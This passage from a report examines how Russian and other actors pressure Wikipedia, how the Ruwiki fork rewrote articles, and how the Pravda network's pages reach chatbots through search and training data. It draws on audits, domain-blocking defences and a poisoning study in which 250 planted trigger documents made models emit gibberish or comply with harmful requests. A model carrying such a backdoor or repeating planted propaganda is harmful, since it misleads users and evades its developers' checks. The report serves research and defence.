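Russian officials have given several reasons for the pressure. The communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, has counted 232 unlawful items that Wikipedia did not remove, and it calls 133 of them fakes about the war. 72news.ru's *Эксперты допустили ужесточение мер против Wikimedia Foundation* (2026) quotes two advisers to government bodies. Alexander Malkevich, who sits on the president's human rights council, sees the matter as one of information security and complains of errors in the article about him. Vladimir Maslov, an adviser to the digital ministry, says almost anyone can insert any information with enough effort. Maslov's point would apply to any open encyclopedia, including accurate ones, and people in many countries make Malkevich's complaint about their own articles. Neither would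 explain why Russia punished the Foundation over Bucha, where Russian troops killed hundreds of civilians.

### Pressure from Washington

US officials have demanded explanations and documents from the Wikimedia Foundation, which is based in the United States. On April 24, 2025, Ed Martin, then the interim US attorney for Washington, D.C., wrote to the Foundation questioning its tax exemption. Kaminsky (2025) first reported the letter in *Trump’s D.C. Prosecutor Threatens Wikipedia’s Tax-Exempt Status*. According to The Signpost (2025), Martin accused the Foundation of "allowing foreign actors to manipulate information and spread propaganda to the American public" and gave it until May 15 to reply. Jewish Journal's *Trump-Appointed Attorney Sends Wikimedia Foundation Questions Over Tax-Exempt Status* (2025) links the letter to Wikipedia's coverage of the war between Israel and Hamas.

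In August two Republicans on the House Oversight Committee (2025), James Comer and Nancy Mace, opened an investigation into attempts by foreign governments and by people at publicly funded universities to influence American opinion through Wikipedia. They relied on a report about anti-Israel editing by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a Jewish civil rights group, and on an Atlantic Council study of how the Pravda network's links got into Wikipedia. They requested policies and correspondence, as well as the names, IP addresses and activity logs of editors disciplined by Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, the elected volunteer panel that settles the English edition's most serious conduct disputes.

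An investigator would need the requested network addresses and activity logs to distinguish a state operation from a group of patriots, and the public cannot see most of them. But a government that obtains them can also identify editors it dislikes, and the editors banned over China had allegedly sought access to the same kind of information. Molly White, who spent six years on the Arbitration Committee, wrote that even an unenforced threat of this kind would make its members' work much harder. Techdirt's *House Republicans Want To Doxx Wikipedia Editors Over Bogus ‘Bias’ Complaints* (2025) argues that the First Amendment gives Congress no power to investigate a private website's editorial decisions. Comer and Mace presented their inquiry as one into organised manipulation, which is easier to defend than an inquiry into opinions, but they also asked for the Foundation's analyses of bias.

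In October Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the Foundation alleging left-wing bias on Wikipedia. His letter, reproduced in the committee's *Chairman Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Left-Wing Ideological Bias on Wikipedia*, cites a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which found that Wikipedia's articles tend to attach more negative sentiment to right-wing political terms than to left-wing ones. Cruz also objected to the list on which editors rate the reliability of sources. They rate CNN and MSNBC "generally reliable" but Fox News "generally unreliable" on politics and science, and they have blacklisted the Heritage Foundation, another conservative think tank. Broadband Breakfast's *Sen. Cruz Says Wikipedia Has ‘Left-Wing Bias’* reports that he asked for records on how the Wikimedia Foundation handles bias and for a list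 of related arbitration cases.

Jacob Rogers, a lawyer for the Foundation, replied through the press that much of the letter rested on "misunderstandings" of how Wikipedia works (Brodkin, 2025, *Ted Cruz doesn’t seem to understand Wikipedia, lawyer for Wikimedia says*). Volunteers, not the Foundation, write the rules and maintain the source list. That answers the suggestion that the Foundation dictates a political line, but volunteers can also compile a slanted list. The list has a lot of influence because a single entry affects what editors may cite in thousands of articles. It also keeps the Russian broadcasters RT and Sputnik out of articles about Ukraine.

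Complaints of bias come from both parties and from Wikipedia editors. In 2025, the office of Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a Democratic congresswoman, published a letter that pressed the Foundation on antisemitism and foreign interference. It noted that Wikipedia's own Arbitration Committee had banned eight editors from articles on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, five of whom were among 30 editors the ADL had accused of bad faith. Britta Gustafson, who has edited since Wikipedia's early days, wrote in Techdirt in July 2026 that many of the moderately controversial articles she works on have "glaring gaps" in neutrality and sourcing. One of Kurek and colleagues' interviewees saw a persistent pro-Ukrainian bias in articles on the war in Ukraine and blamed Western news sources that were slow to report Ukrainian failures.

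None of this establishes that Wikipedia leans left overall. The Manhattan Institute's measure compares the tone of passages, and an article about a politician convicted of a crime will sound negative even if it is fair. Earlier research found Wikipedia no more biased than articles written by experts. Gustafson also defends Wikipedia's decision that summer to ban Larry Sanger, a co-founder who has long accused it of bias, arguing that Sanger broke its rules by recruiting followers to help change them.

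The American letters are unusual in citing AI as a reason for concern. Cruz wrote that every major large language model had trained on Wikipedia, and the House Oversight Committee said when announcing its inquiry that Americans "and increasingly AI chatbots" rely on the site. This is some of the most direct evidence so far that reliance by AI can draw political pressure onto an authority. The evidence is limited because the officials also gave other reasons, and American conservatives had founded a rival encyclopedia, Conservapedia, long before chatbots were popular. Turkey and Russia also had motives unrelated to AI for their campaigns against Wikipedia.

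### How Ruwiki rewrote the Russian Wikipedia

Wikipedia's licence lets anyone copy its articles and publish a changed version, known as a *fork*. In June 2023 Vladimir Medeyko, a former director of Russia's Wikimedia chapter, launched Ruwiki, a fork of the Russian Wikipedia edited to comply with Russian law. China had already encouraged domestic alternatives such as Baidu Baike, but their articles had to be written. Medeyko started with about 1.9 million articles that volunteers had written over two decades, and only needed to change those that conflicted with Russian law.

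Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork*, identified which articles Ruwiki had changed. They matched articles by title and searched the history of each Wikipedia article for Ruwiki's latest version. If it was there, Ruwiki had copied the article without changing it. If not, they compared Ruwiki's text with the last version the two sites shared, which isolated the changes made by Ruwiki's own editors. Comparing the two sites directly would have been misleading because Wikipedia's volunteers kept editing after the copy was made.

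Between May and September 2023, 97.3% of the articles were exact copies and 0.9% were missing or inaccessible. Ruwiki's editors had changed the remaining 1.75%, or 33,664 articles, though in nearly half of those they had altered only things like categories, references and formatting. But the changed articles were popular. They received 14.2% of the Russian Wikipedia's page views, and those with altered text received 9.6%, ten times their share of the articles. Someone checking Ruwiki's accuracy would therefore find far more of the changes by sampling articles in proportion to their page views than by picking at random.

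Articles linked to both Russia and Ukraine were by far the most likely to have been changed, at 77.5%. To sort the changes by kind, the researchers had an OpenAI model summarise each one in at most 40 words, then grouped similar summaries automatically. The model then named the groups and moved summaries that did not fit.

| Kind of change | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Reassigning territory from Ukraine to Russia | 24.2% |
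| Updating templates and other metadata | 18.2% |
| Labels on cultural topics, including age ratings | 11.8% |
| Replacing terms for the war, such as "invasion" | 11.2% |
| Removing notices that urge caution in editing | 10.4% |
| Rewording information about sanctions | 8.2% |
| Adding tags about Russian law on medicines | 5.3% |
| LGBT rights and history | 0.5% |
| Other | 10.2% |

The three groups about territory, the war and sanctions make up about 44% of the classified changes. Many of these edits altered only a few words. Ruwiki changed the location of Zburevsky Kut, a bay in the Dnipro delta, from "Kherson region, Ukraine" to the Kherson region of Russia. An article on Vladimir Samokish said he was under sanctions because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Ruwiki kept the mention of the sanctions but deleted the reason. Editors also added links to Russian government websites and removed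 links to Ukrainian ones.

The rest of the table gives reason for caution about the word "manipulation" in the paper's title, because much of Ruwiki's work was routine. One change in the researchers' examples corrected the broadcast times of a television quiz. The categories are also approximate. The same model sorted the summaries and judged how well they fitted, and it initially rejected nearly all the summaries in the LGBT group. The data cover only Ruwiki's first months and leave out articles it wrote from scratch, so its treatment of later events could be quite different.

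Ruwiki's editors made 53% of their edits on weekdays between 8:00 and 17:00 UTC (11 a.m. to 8 p.m. in Moscow), compared with 40% for the Russian Wikipedia. The researchers suggest that many of Ruwiki's editors may be paid, but add that Wikipedia's Russian-speaking editors may simply be spread across more time zones. Working hours reveal little about a single suspicious account. Out of 20 edits, about 11 would fall in those hours if the account followed Ruwiki's pattern and eight if it followed Wikipedia's, a difference that chance could easily produce.

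Ruwiki's founder has said openly that it follows Russian law, so nobody has to guess the purpose of its changes, as they would with an anonymous account's edits. The paper does not show that officials direct individual edits, and officials may not need to if the editors already know what the law forbids. With Ruwiki available, Russia would also lose less by blocking Wikipedia, because readers would still have nearly all of Wikipedia's articles.

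Medeyko announced in 2023 that Ruwiki's text would be used to train language models. Wikipedia's volunteers wrote most of that text, so the effect of the altered articles on a model trained on it would be hard to notice in a general test of accuracy.

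## The Pravda network and chatbots that search the web

Ruwiki's editors changed an encyclopedia one article at a time, whereas the Pravda network relies on volume. Its software copies pro-Russian posts and news reports, translates them, and publishes thousands every day across dozens of websites. Hardly anyone reads the sites. In 2025 several research groups concluded that the material was meant for machines, but they disagreed about how much of it reaches chatbots' answers.

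### From one French site to 193

In 2023 VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign interference online, came across pravda-fr.com. VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024) describes how that site led the agency to a network of at least 193. Four sites aimed at other Western countries shared its page template and its IP address in Russia. Through an identical browser icon and neighbouring IP addresses, VIGINUM then found 41 sites for occupied or contested parts of Ukraine, such as kherson-news.ru, which the operators had created between April and December 2022. The remaining 147 carried mostly local news for Russian and Ukrainian towns, and the oldest dated from 2013.

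These sites copied all their content from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies such as TASS and RIA Novosti, and the websites of local institutions. The five Western sites also used machine translation. One French article referred to Catherine Colonna, then France's foreign minister, as "The Column". The five sites published 152,464 articles in less than three months, but by one estimate they averaged only 31,000 visits each in November 2023.

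VIGINUM later linked the network to TigerWeb, a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea, and the EU sanctioned the company and its founder in July 2025. Neither step stopped the sites. EDMO's *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU* (2024) reported that the network had expanded significantly within weeks of VIGINUM's report. The latest count, in *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) by the Finnish research firm CheckFirst, is 15,046,455 articles from 88 sites in 47 languages, collected by October 28, 2026. CheckFirst's figures work out to about 18,600 articles a day in 2025 and 17,300 a day so far in 2026, so the pace has levelled off.

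### Why researchers inferred a machine audience

The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) argues that the network is aimed at machines. It found the sites almost unusable, with no search function, pictures that overlapped the text, and home pages that often stopped scrolling after a few items. The site for the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. Half of the network's 67 Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. The 12 working X accounts followed one another and had few other followers. The Russian state broadcaster RT has a polished website, which shows that Russian propagandists know how to build a human audience when they want one.

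The researchers considered three motives, which could all apply at once. The operators might be engaged in LLM grooming, writing for automated crawlers. They might want to saturate the web so that journalists and Wikipedia editors come across their pages. Or they might be exploiting people's tendency to believe claims they have seen in several places. The researchers judged automated systems the most likely audience, but said only that the network "may have been custom-built" for language models.

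Later accounts were more certain of the network's intent. Eight days afterwards, *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), by NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings of news sites, said NewsGuard had "confirmed" a deliberate strategy. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, calls the network "almost certainly intended" to shape models' answers. But neither the American Sunlight Project nor NewsGuard cites any instruction or message from TigerWeb about AI. NewsGuard quotes John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy who now makes propaganda in Moscow, telling a round table there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI." Dougan is best known for his own fake news sites, so his remark shows that the idea was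 circulating among Russian propagandists, not that TigerWeb had adopted it.

The timing does not prove that the network was built to target language models either. The American Sunlight Project notes that the network appeared a few months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but this is true only of the sites for Western countries. Similar sites for Ukraine had been running since April 2022, and the oldest sites VIGINUM identified predate ChatGPT by nine years. The operators seem to have extended an existing system to new countries. A contractor whose client counts articles also has little reason to fix the scrolling, which could explain the bad design. The search-engine optimisation that VIGINUM found would make sense even if language models did not exist.

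Documents from a separate Russian organisation do state an aim of influencing AI. The Ukrainian news site Glavcom summarises a Bloomberg investigation of 73 documents, dated from May 2023 to April 2026, about the work of the Social Design Agency, a Kremlin-linked contractor under US, British and EU sanctions. A plan for Germany called for about 200,000 web pages and at least 100 edits a month, partly to influence search results and to "train" six AI platforms. Another plan, proposed less than two months before a parliamentary election in Armenia, was to create an imitation Wikipedia there. Because the planners named AI as a target, this is much better evidence than the poor scrolling on the Pravda network's sites that sources attract new manipulation when AI systems rely on them. However, these were proposals, and a contractor seeking funding has good reason to mention a fashionable technology.

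### A shaky figure of 3.6 million

News reports often say the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year. The American Sunlight Project estimated this by counting the articles on ten randomly chosen sites over 48 hours, multiplying the average of 213 per site by 97 sites, and scaling the result up to a year. One Serbian-language site supplied 1,112 of the 2,134 articles in the sample, so a different ten sites could have produced a very different total. The US site, which was not in the sample, published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together.

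The researchers warned that their estimate was probably too low, and for 2025 it was. CheckFirst has since counted 6.8 million articles from that year. NewsGuard used the same figure to say that the network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and that these were now "incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems". CheckFirst's totals leave only about 3 million from June 2023 to the end of 2024, although it removed possible duplicates. More importantly, publishing an article does not put it into a chatbot's answer. A search may never return the page, and a model may ignore or rebut it.

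### Links on Wikipedia and X

VIGINUM found an early case on the French Wikipedia. On December 22, 2023, a user created an article on Operation Prosperity Guardian, a US-led naval mission in the Red Sea. The next day another user cited two pages from pravda-fr.com, both copied from pro-Russian Telegram channels.

In March 2025 DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reported that a systematic search with CheckFirst had found 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 language editions. The Russian edition had 922 of the links and the Ukrainian 580, together 79% of the total. The English edition had 133, the French 28 and the German 19. Editors linked most often to crimea-news.com, one of the old local news sites.

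DFRLab interprets these links as part of a strategy to shape the historical record, but its description of the pages allows a more innocent explanation. Editors may have searched for a source for an ordinary fact and used the first page that had it, like the editors in Miller and colleagues' study who cited state media on traffic accidents. Many of the Russian articles were biographies or dealt with regional politics. The Ukrainian ones often documented Russian military losses and called the war an invasion, which the Kremlin would not want. The links are still a problem because an editor who knows not to cite RT may fail to recognise the same story at another address, and a reader may assume that somebody has checked the source.

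Counting links can also overstate support for the network. On X, users can attach corrections called Community Notes to other people's posts. DFRLab found 153 notes that linked to the network, most of them to expose its claims. About 110 offered counter-evidence, and about 70 called some content fake. DFRLab also asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini about the network's sites. None of the four warned the user, even though some of the sources they listed were reports exposing the network.

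### NewsGuard's test of ten chatbots

NewsGuard's audit of March 2025 was the first attempt to measure how often chatbots repeat the network's claims. Its analysts chose 15 false claims that the network had spread and put each to ten major chatbots in three ways, which gave 450 answers. They used an "innocent" prompt to ask neutrally whether the claim was true, a "leading" prompt to ask for details as if it were true, and a "malign" prompt to try to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards.

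The chatbots repeated false claims in 33.6% of answers, declined to judge them in 18.2% and debunked them in 48.2%. Six of the ten gave reasons when asked why Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, had banned Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, though he had not banned it. Four accepted a story, based on a staged video, that soldiers of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump. Eight of the ten showed their sources, and seven of those eight cited the Pravda network. 56 answers linked to the Pravda network's false stories.

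The 33% figure is a poor measure of what an ordinary user would see. A third of the prompts were malign, meaning they simulated a propagandist, and NewsGuard did not publish separate results for each prompt style. The malign prompts may account for much of the 33%, but not all of it, because some failures came from a neutral question about the effigy and a leading one about Truth Social. NewsGuard also scored strictly, counting an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim, even with a warning to be cautious.

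The audit also cannot show that the network caused the false answers. The network copies its stories from other sources, so a chatbot could have found the same claim in a Telegram post or on a Russian news agency's site. About 151 answers repeated a false claim. Fewer than 56 of these linked to the network's version, because the 56 answers with such links include some that debunked the claim. A NewsGuard audit in June 2024, which used claims from Dougan's fake news sites, found a failure rate of 32%. The similar result suggests that chatbots were generally prone to repeating false news stories, and that the Pravda network benefited from this weakness but may not have caused it.

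### A reply that blames gaps in coverage

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) attributes the citations to data voids. When a subject is well covered, reliable pages fill the top of the search results, far above the network's copies. For an obscure or invented event, the only matching pages may be those that spread the story, so the chatbot cites them.

To test the idea, the researchers asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 13 yes-or-no questions on April 22, 2025. Five came from NewsGuard's report. Another five concerned narrow claims the researchers had found only in pro-Kremlin sources, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. The last three were general questions that major news outlets had covered thoroughly, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. The researchers asked each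 chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, collecting 416 answers.

Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported the false claim, and 34, or 8%, cited the network. The citations were unevenly spread:

| Kind of question | Questions | Answers | Answers citing the network | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From NewsGuard's report | 5 | 160 | 14 | 8.8% |
| Narrow claims | 5 | 160 | 20 | 12.5% |
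| General claims | 3 | 96 | 0 | 0% |

Most of the citations did little harm. Of the 34 answers that cited the network, four used its pages to support a false claim. Ten others presented the matter as conflicting reports, ten called the claim unverified, nine associated it with disinformation outlets or campaigns, and only one identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. Gemini supported false claims more often than any other chatbot, in 13.5% of its answers, yet it never cited the network. Repeating false claims and citing the network are therefore partly separate failures, so fixing one may not fix the other.

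The researchers conclude that gaps in reliable coverage, rather than successful grooming, explain the citations. The pattern fits their view, but the sample is effectively small because the chatbots tended to give the same answer each time they were asked a question. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 citations and Grok-2 the other six, and on three of the questions Copilot cited the network all eight times. Of the 52 combinations of chatbot and question, only five ever produced a citation. Twelve of the 52 involved general questions, and none of those twelve produced one. If the five had been distributed at random, there would still be about a 25% chance of that result. The paper's statistical test treats the 416 answers as separate observations, which makes the difference look more certain than it is.

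Other evidence offers better support. VIGINUM had seen the same pattern on Google in 2023, when pravda-fr.com did not appear among the first results for "France Ukraine" but came top for the odd phrase "leader palestine syndicate". Liu and colleagues came closer to an experiment by planting posts, which influenced answers about an invented concept far more often than answers on a much-discussed matter of opinion.

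### Gaps that somebody makes or finds

Data voids and grooming are compatible explanations. A data void explains why a bad page reaches the top of the search results, and grooming is one possible reason someone published it. A network that publishes 18,000 articles a day on all kinds of subjects will fill many voids without targeting them.

Propagandists can also create a data void. When they invent an event, such as the ban on Truth Social, their own pages are at first the only ones about it, because journalists cannot debunk a story before they hear it. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that data voids "may be artificially created" and that they cannot rule out a campaign aimed at particular queries. They doubt that the Pravda network is such a campaign, because it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject, while a campaign aimed at voids would concentrate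 on obscure topics. This is a reasonable argument about the network's operators, but it does not apply to the people who invent the stories the network copies.

The study also tests only part of the original theory. The American Sunlight Project worried mainly about training data, but a citation shows what a chatbot found in a search. If a model had learned the network's views in training, it might repeat them on general questions without citing anything. Alyukov and colleagues did check whether answers supported the false claims, and few answers did, but three general questions are too few to detect a slight change in emphasis. DFRLab has since found around 40,000 of the network's English-language articles in Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages that many AI developers use for training.

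### Why the two audits disagree

The audits took place within weeks of each other and tested some of the same chatbots. Their results differ far more on how often the chatbots repeated false claims than on how often the chatbots cited the network.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | 15 claims, each in neutral, leading and malign form | 13 neutral yes-or-no questions |
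| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated or supported the false claim | 33.6% | 5.0% |
| Linked to the network | 12.4% | 8.2% |
| Full list of prompts published | No | Yes |

Wording probably explains much of the gap in the fourth row. NewsGuard asked why Zelensky had banned Truth Social, while Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had. A chatbot can answer the second question with a plain "no", but to answer the first correctly it has to reject the user's premise. Alyukov and colleagues also used no equivalent of NewsGuard's malign prompts. They criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts and for mixing up false claims that chatbots repeated with those they flagged as disinformation. The second criticism seems too strong, because NewsGuard counted debunks separately, though it did treat a claim repeated with a caveat as a failure.

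NewsGuard's own report may also have changed the result. By April, anyone who searched for the Truth Social story could find a widely quoted article explaining that it was false. In the later study, no chatbot cited the network on that question. Publicity about the report may have given the chatbots an accurate source to find, the developers may have fixed an embarrassing example, or the neutral wording may have made the question easy. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

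NewsGuard's figure is best read as a measure of how chatbots perform under pressure, including from users who want propaganda. The audit by Alyukov and colleagues comes closer to what a curious user would see when checking a rumour. Neither audit estimates how often people ask such questions, so neither shows how many users encounter the network's claims. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies publish aggregated data on real use. They also warn that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, so alarming reports from Western researchers could help the operators win funding.

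### Tests in 2026 and in other languages

The models in both audits are now out of date, and no test of comparable size has established how their successors handle the network. In a small test by the German public broadcaster NDR, chatbots cited the network in two of 30 queries (6.7%), according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. That rate looks slightly better than those of 2025, but with only 30 queries the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 22%. NDR also found that Telegram channels supplied 80% of the sources for the network's German site.

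Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported in July that researchers had again found chatbots citing sanctioned Russian media. ChatGPT now limits some of its background searches to named sites and cites official sources more often. These changes ought to keep the Pravda network out of answers on subjects that official sources cover, but they will do less to keep out invented stories about which those sources have published nothing.

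Tests in English may also give too favourable a picture. In 2025 the researcher Ihor Samokhodskyi asked six chatbots seven questions about Russian war propaganda, according to Centrum.cz. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answered 86 to 95% correctly and never openly endorsed the propaganda, though they sometimes presented established facts as one of two viewpoints. The Chinese model DeepSeek was accurate in English and Ukrainian, but used Kremlin terms in 29% of its Russian answers, or two of seven. Alice, made by the Russian company Yandex, supported the Kremlin's position in 86% of its Russian answers and refused to answer 86% of the same questions in English. When asked about the Bucha massacre, it first generated a true answer and then replaced it with a refusal.

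Models can show such differences even without searching the web, so planted pages may not be the cause. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) tested four downloadable models on ten Russian narratives about the war, in Ukrainian, Russian and English. All four were built on Google's Gemma 3, and developers had adapted three of them for particular languages. The Ukrainian-oriented model Lapa resisted Russian disinformation least when the researchers asked in Russian, while the Russian-oriented Saiga rejected it most firmly. An audit that finds more propaganda in answers in Russian therefore needs a comparison with search switched off before it can attribute the difference to the Pravda network or any other site.

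### Blocking sites before the model reads them

The obvious remedy is to block the network's domains. When a chatbot searches the web, the search tool returns a list of addresses. The developer can compare these with a list of blocked domains and discard any matches before the model reads the pages. This requires no retraining and takes effect immediately for every user. VIGINUM and the American Sunlight Project have already published the domains they know of, and CheckFirst sells a feed that includes the network's domains and hosting infrastructure. Users would lose little, since everything on these sites is copied from elsewhere.

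The network became easier to block when it moved most of its sites from separate domains, such as pravda-fr.com, to subdomains of a single registered domain, news-pravda.com (for example, france.news-pravda.com). Of the 182 addresses the American Sunlight Project listed, 137 ended in news-pravda.com. A filter that compares registered domains could block all 137 with one entry, along with any subdomains added later, while a filter that compares full addresses would need a separate entry for each existing and new subdomain.

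NewsGuard objects that the operators can register a new domain the day after a developer blocks the old ones. VIGINUM named five sites for Western countries in February 2024, and by June the network's Pravda branch had 59 domains and subdomains. Because the network copies articles automatically, a new site can have thousands of them within days. But a new domain has no established place in search results, so the operators would lose some visibility if they moved often. VIGINUM connected the original sites through shared templates, icons and servers, and a developer could block pages with those features on any domain until the operators change them.

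How much protection this gives depends on how quickly list-keepers spot new domains. If they take two weeks, the network can supply answers about current stories until then. That may be enough time to spread a rumour just before an election, but it would be of little use for changing how chatbots describe the causes of the war.

A bigger obstacle is that other sites carry the same claims. As NewsGuard also points out, blocking the network does not block the Telegram channels and news agencies it copies from. Nor does it block a Wikipedia article that relies on one of its pages. *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) measured how often search engines return pages that support pro-Kremlin narratives, using results collected from four search engines in January 2024 for queries on 20 narratives in nine languages. Trained coders judged 2,183 pages and found that 388 (18%) supported the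 narrative, ranging from 8% of the Hindi pages to 36% of the Russian ones. A list of known propaganda domains, merged from four public sources, missed most of the 388 pages because many were on ordinary news sites and blogs.

Those results do not mean a developer should block the ordinary sites too. One of the 20 narratives was that sanctions against Russia mainly harm the European Union, which an honest economist could argue. Even the coders often disagreed about whether a page endorsed a narrative or merely discussed it. The best language model that Tonneau and colleagues tried scored 0.73 on F1, which combines the share of flagged pages that support a narrative with the share of supportive pages that are flagged. If both shares were 73%, a filter built on that model would miss about a quarter of the supportive pages, and about a quarter of the pages it removed would not be supportive.

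Domain blocking suits the Pravda network unusually well because its sites publish no original material, so users lose nothing when they are blocked. To address gaps in coverage, Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines attach a warning to queries with few reliable results and pass it to chatbots. A chatbot could then tell the user that it found no trustworthy report of the event. NewsGuard scores such an answer as a failure to refute the claim, but it may be the best answer a chatbot can give when the only pages on a story come from the people spreading it.

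## Propaganda in training data

On the day a developer discovers a propaganda site, it can block its chatbot from fetching the site's pages. It cannot as easily remove what the model learned from those pages before release, so DFRLab considers propaganda harder to fix in training data than in search results. But a page must get past several obstacles before it reaches a model, and even then it may not affect the model's answers.

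### From web page to model

Many developers start from Common Crawl, a web archive that adds roughly two billion pages in each monthly crawl. Other groups filter the archive into cleaner datasets, such as FineWeb and CulturaX. Developers filter these datasets again, mix in other material and train a model on the result.

A site can ask crawlers to keep its pages out of the archive through a file called robots.txt, although crawlers can ignore the request. The Pravda network's file instead links to a sitemap, a list of its pages for crawlers, as any site that wants to rank on Google might do. Some sites keep their text out of the archive by accident. Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that republish state media under other names, built news pages that load their text only when a browser runs a script. Common Crawl's software does not run scripts, and DFRLab found no article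 text in the archived pages it checked.

Filters then remove pages by address, by signs of poor quality and by repetition. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes such filters for a model that the Latvian company Tilde trained on 34 European languages. The filters discarded documents of fewer than 50 words and, for most languages, any document in which more than half the paragraphs largely repeated earlier text. The repetition rule should remove many Pravda pages, since the network copies everything it publishes. However, one copy of each story survives, and a translation shares too few words with the original to count as a repeat.

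Publishers who block crawlers also leave government-controlled outlets with a larger share of the training data. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb for state media, counting both independent public broadcasters such as the BBC and government mouthpieces such as RT. State media supplied only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, but government-controlled outlets' share of those pages had risen from 39% in 2013 to 93%. Much of the rise came after mid-2024, when the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold, probably because the outlets had blocked crawlers, while the number from controlled outlets changed far less.

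### Forty thousand pages among billions

In November 2024 Common Crawl held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site. A year later it held about 40,000, according to an audit DFRLab published in April 2026. Those pages accumulated over many crawls, so they make up at most 0.002% of the two billion items in a single crawl. DFRLab concedes that the number is tiny by comparison, but writes that such material "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy.

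The audit does not measure this effect, and there is reason to doubt that the network adds much. Li and colleagues found 8.26 million English pages from Russian state-controlled outlets in FineWeb, about 200 times as many as DFRLab found from the Pravda site. A developer worried about the Kremlin's views in English training data would have to start with RT and TASS, whose articles the network copies.

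Measuring propaganda as a share of the whole archive can also understate the risk, because most pages have nothing to do with the war. If only 1,000 archived pages mentioned a rumour and the network had published 400 of them, the network would supply 40% of what a model could learn about that rumour. A share of the whole archive can also understate the risk in languages with little text online. State media make up 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian pages in FineWeb's multilingual edition, and more than half of those state media pages come from controlled outlets.

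### What a model can recite

An archived page may never reach a model, because each developer filters the archive differently. Few publish the result, so DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that outsiders can run. A *base* model continues whatever text it receives, because it has not yet been trained to be a chat assistant. DFRLab gave it the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it produced the rest.

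| Material | What Common Crawl held | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RT article on supposed US biolabs in Ukraine, January 2023 | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, a site of Russia's Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages | Not reproduced |
| Glassbridge news pages | Pages without article text | Not reproduced |
| Chinese state television press release, distributed through Glassbridge sites | Readable text | Almost word for word |

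The RT result is good evidence that Meta trained the model on the article or on another site's copy of it. The Doppelgänger result is harder to interpret. DFRLab takes it to show that a text can be in the archive without being in the training data. That is true, but a model can also learn from a text without being able to recite it.

Bergmanis and colleagues ran a similar test on documents they knew their model had seen. They took 965 documents from the end of its training data, gave the model the first half of each and compared its continuation with the second half. Only 51 continuations overlapped substantially with the original, and 36 of those were computer code or paired translations, which are easier to predict. The other 15 included an Estonian medical document that appeared several times in the training data. Repetition may also explain why Llama recited an RT article with 17 archived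 copies but nothing from a site whose many pages may each have appeared only once or twice.

Most of the Pravda network's material could not be tested, because the Llama model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, and DFRLab found few large base models available to the public. Nobody has yet shown that the 40,000 pages changed a model. Even a model that can complete RT's article from its first sentence may still answer correctly when a user asks whether the biolabs story is true.

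### What 250 documents did

DFRLab supports its warning with an experiment by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then a run of random words.

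The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 on models of every size. The models produced gibberish after the trigger phrase and wrote normally without it. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the planted documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data. The attack's success therefore depended on the number of planted documents rather than their share of the training data. The same was true in smaller experiments with two other triggered behaviours, switching from English to German and complying with harmful requests.

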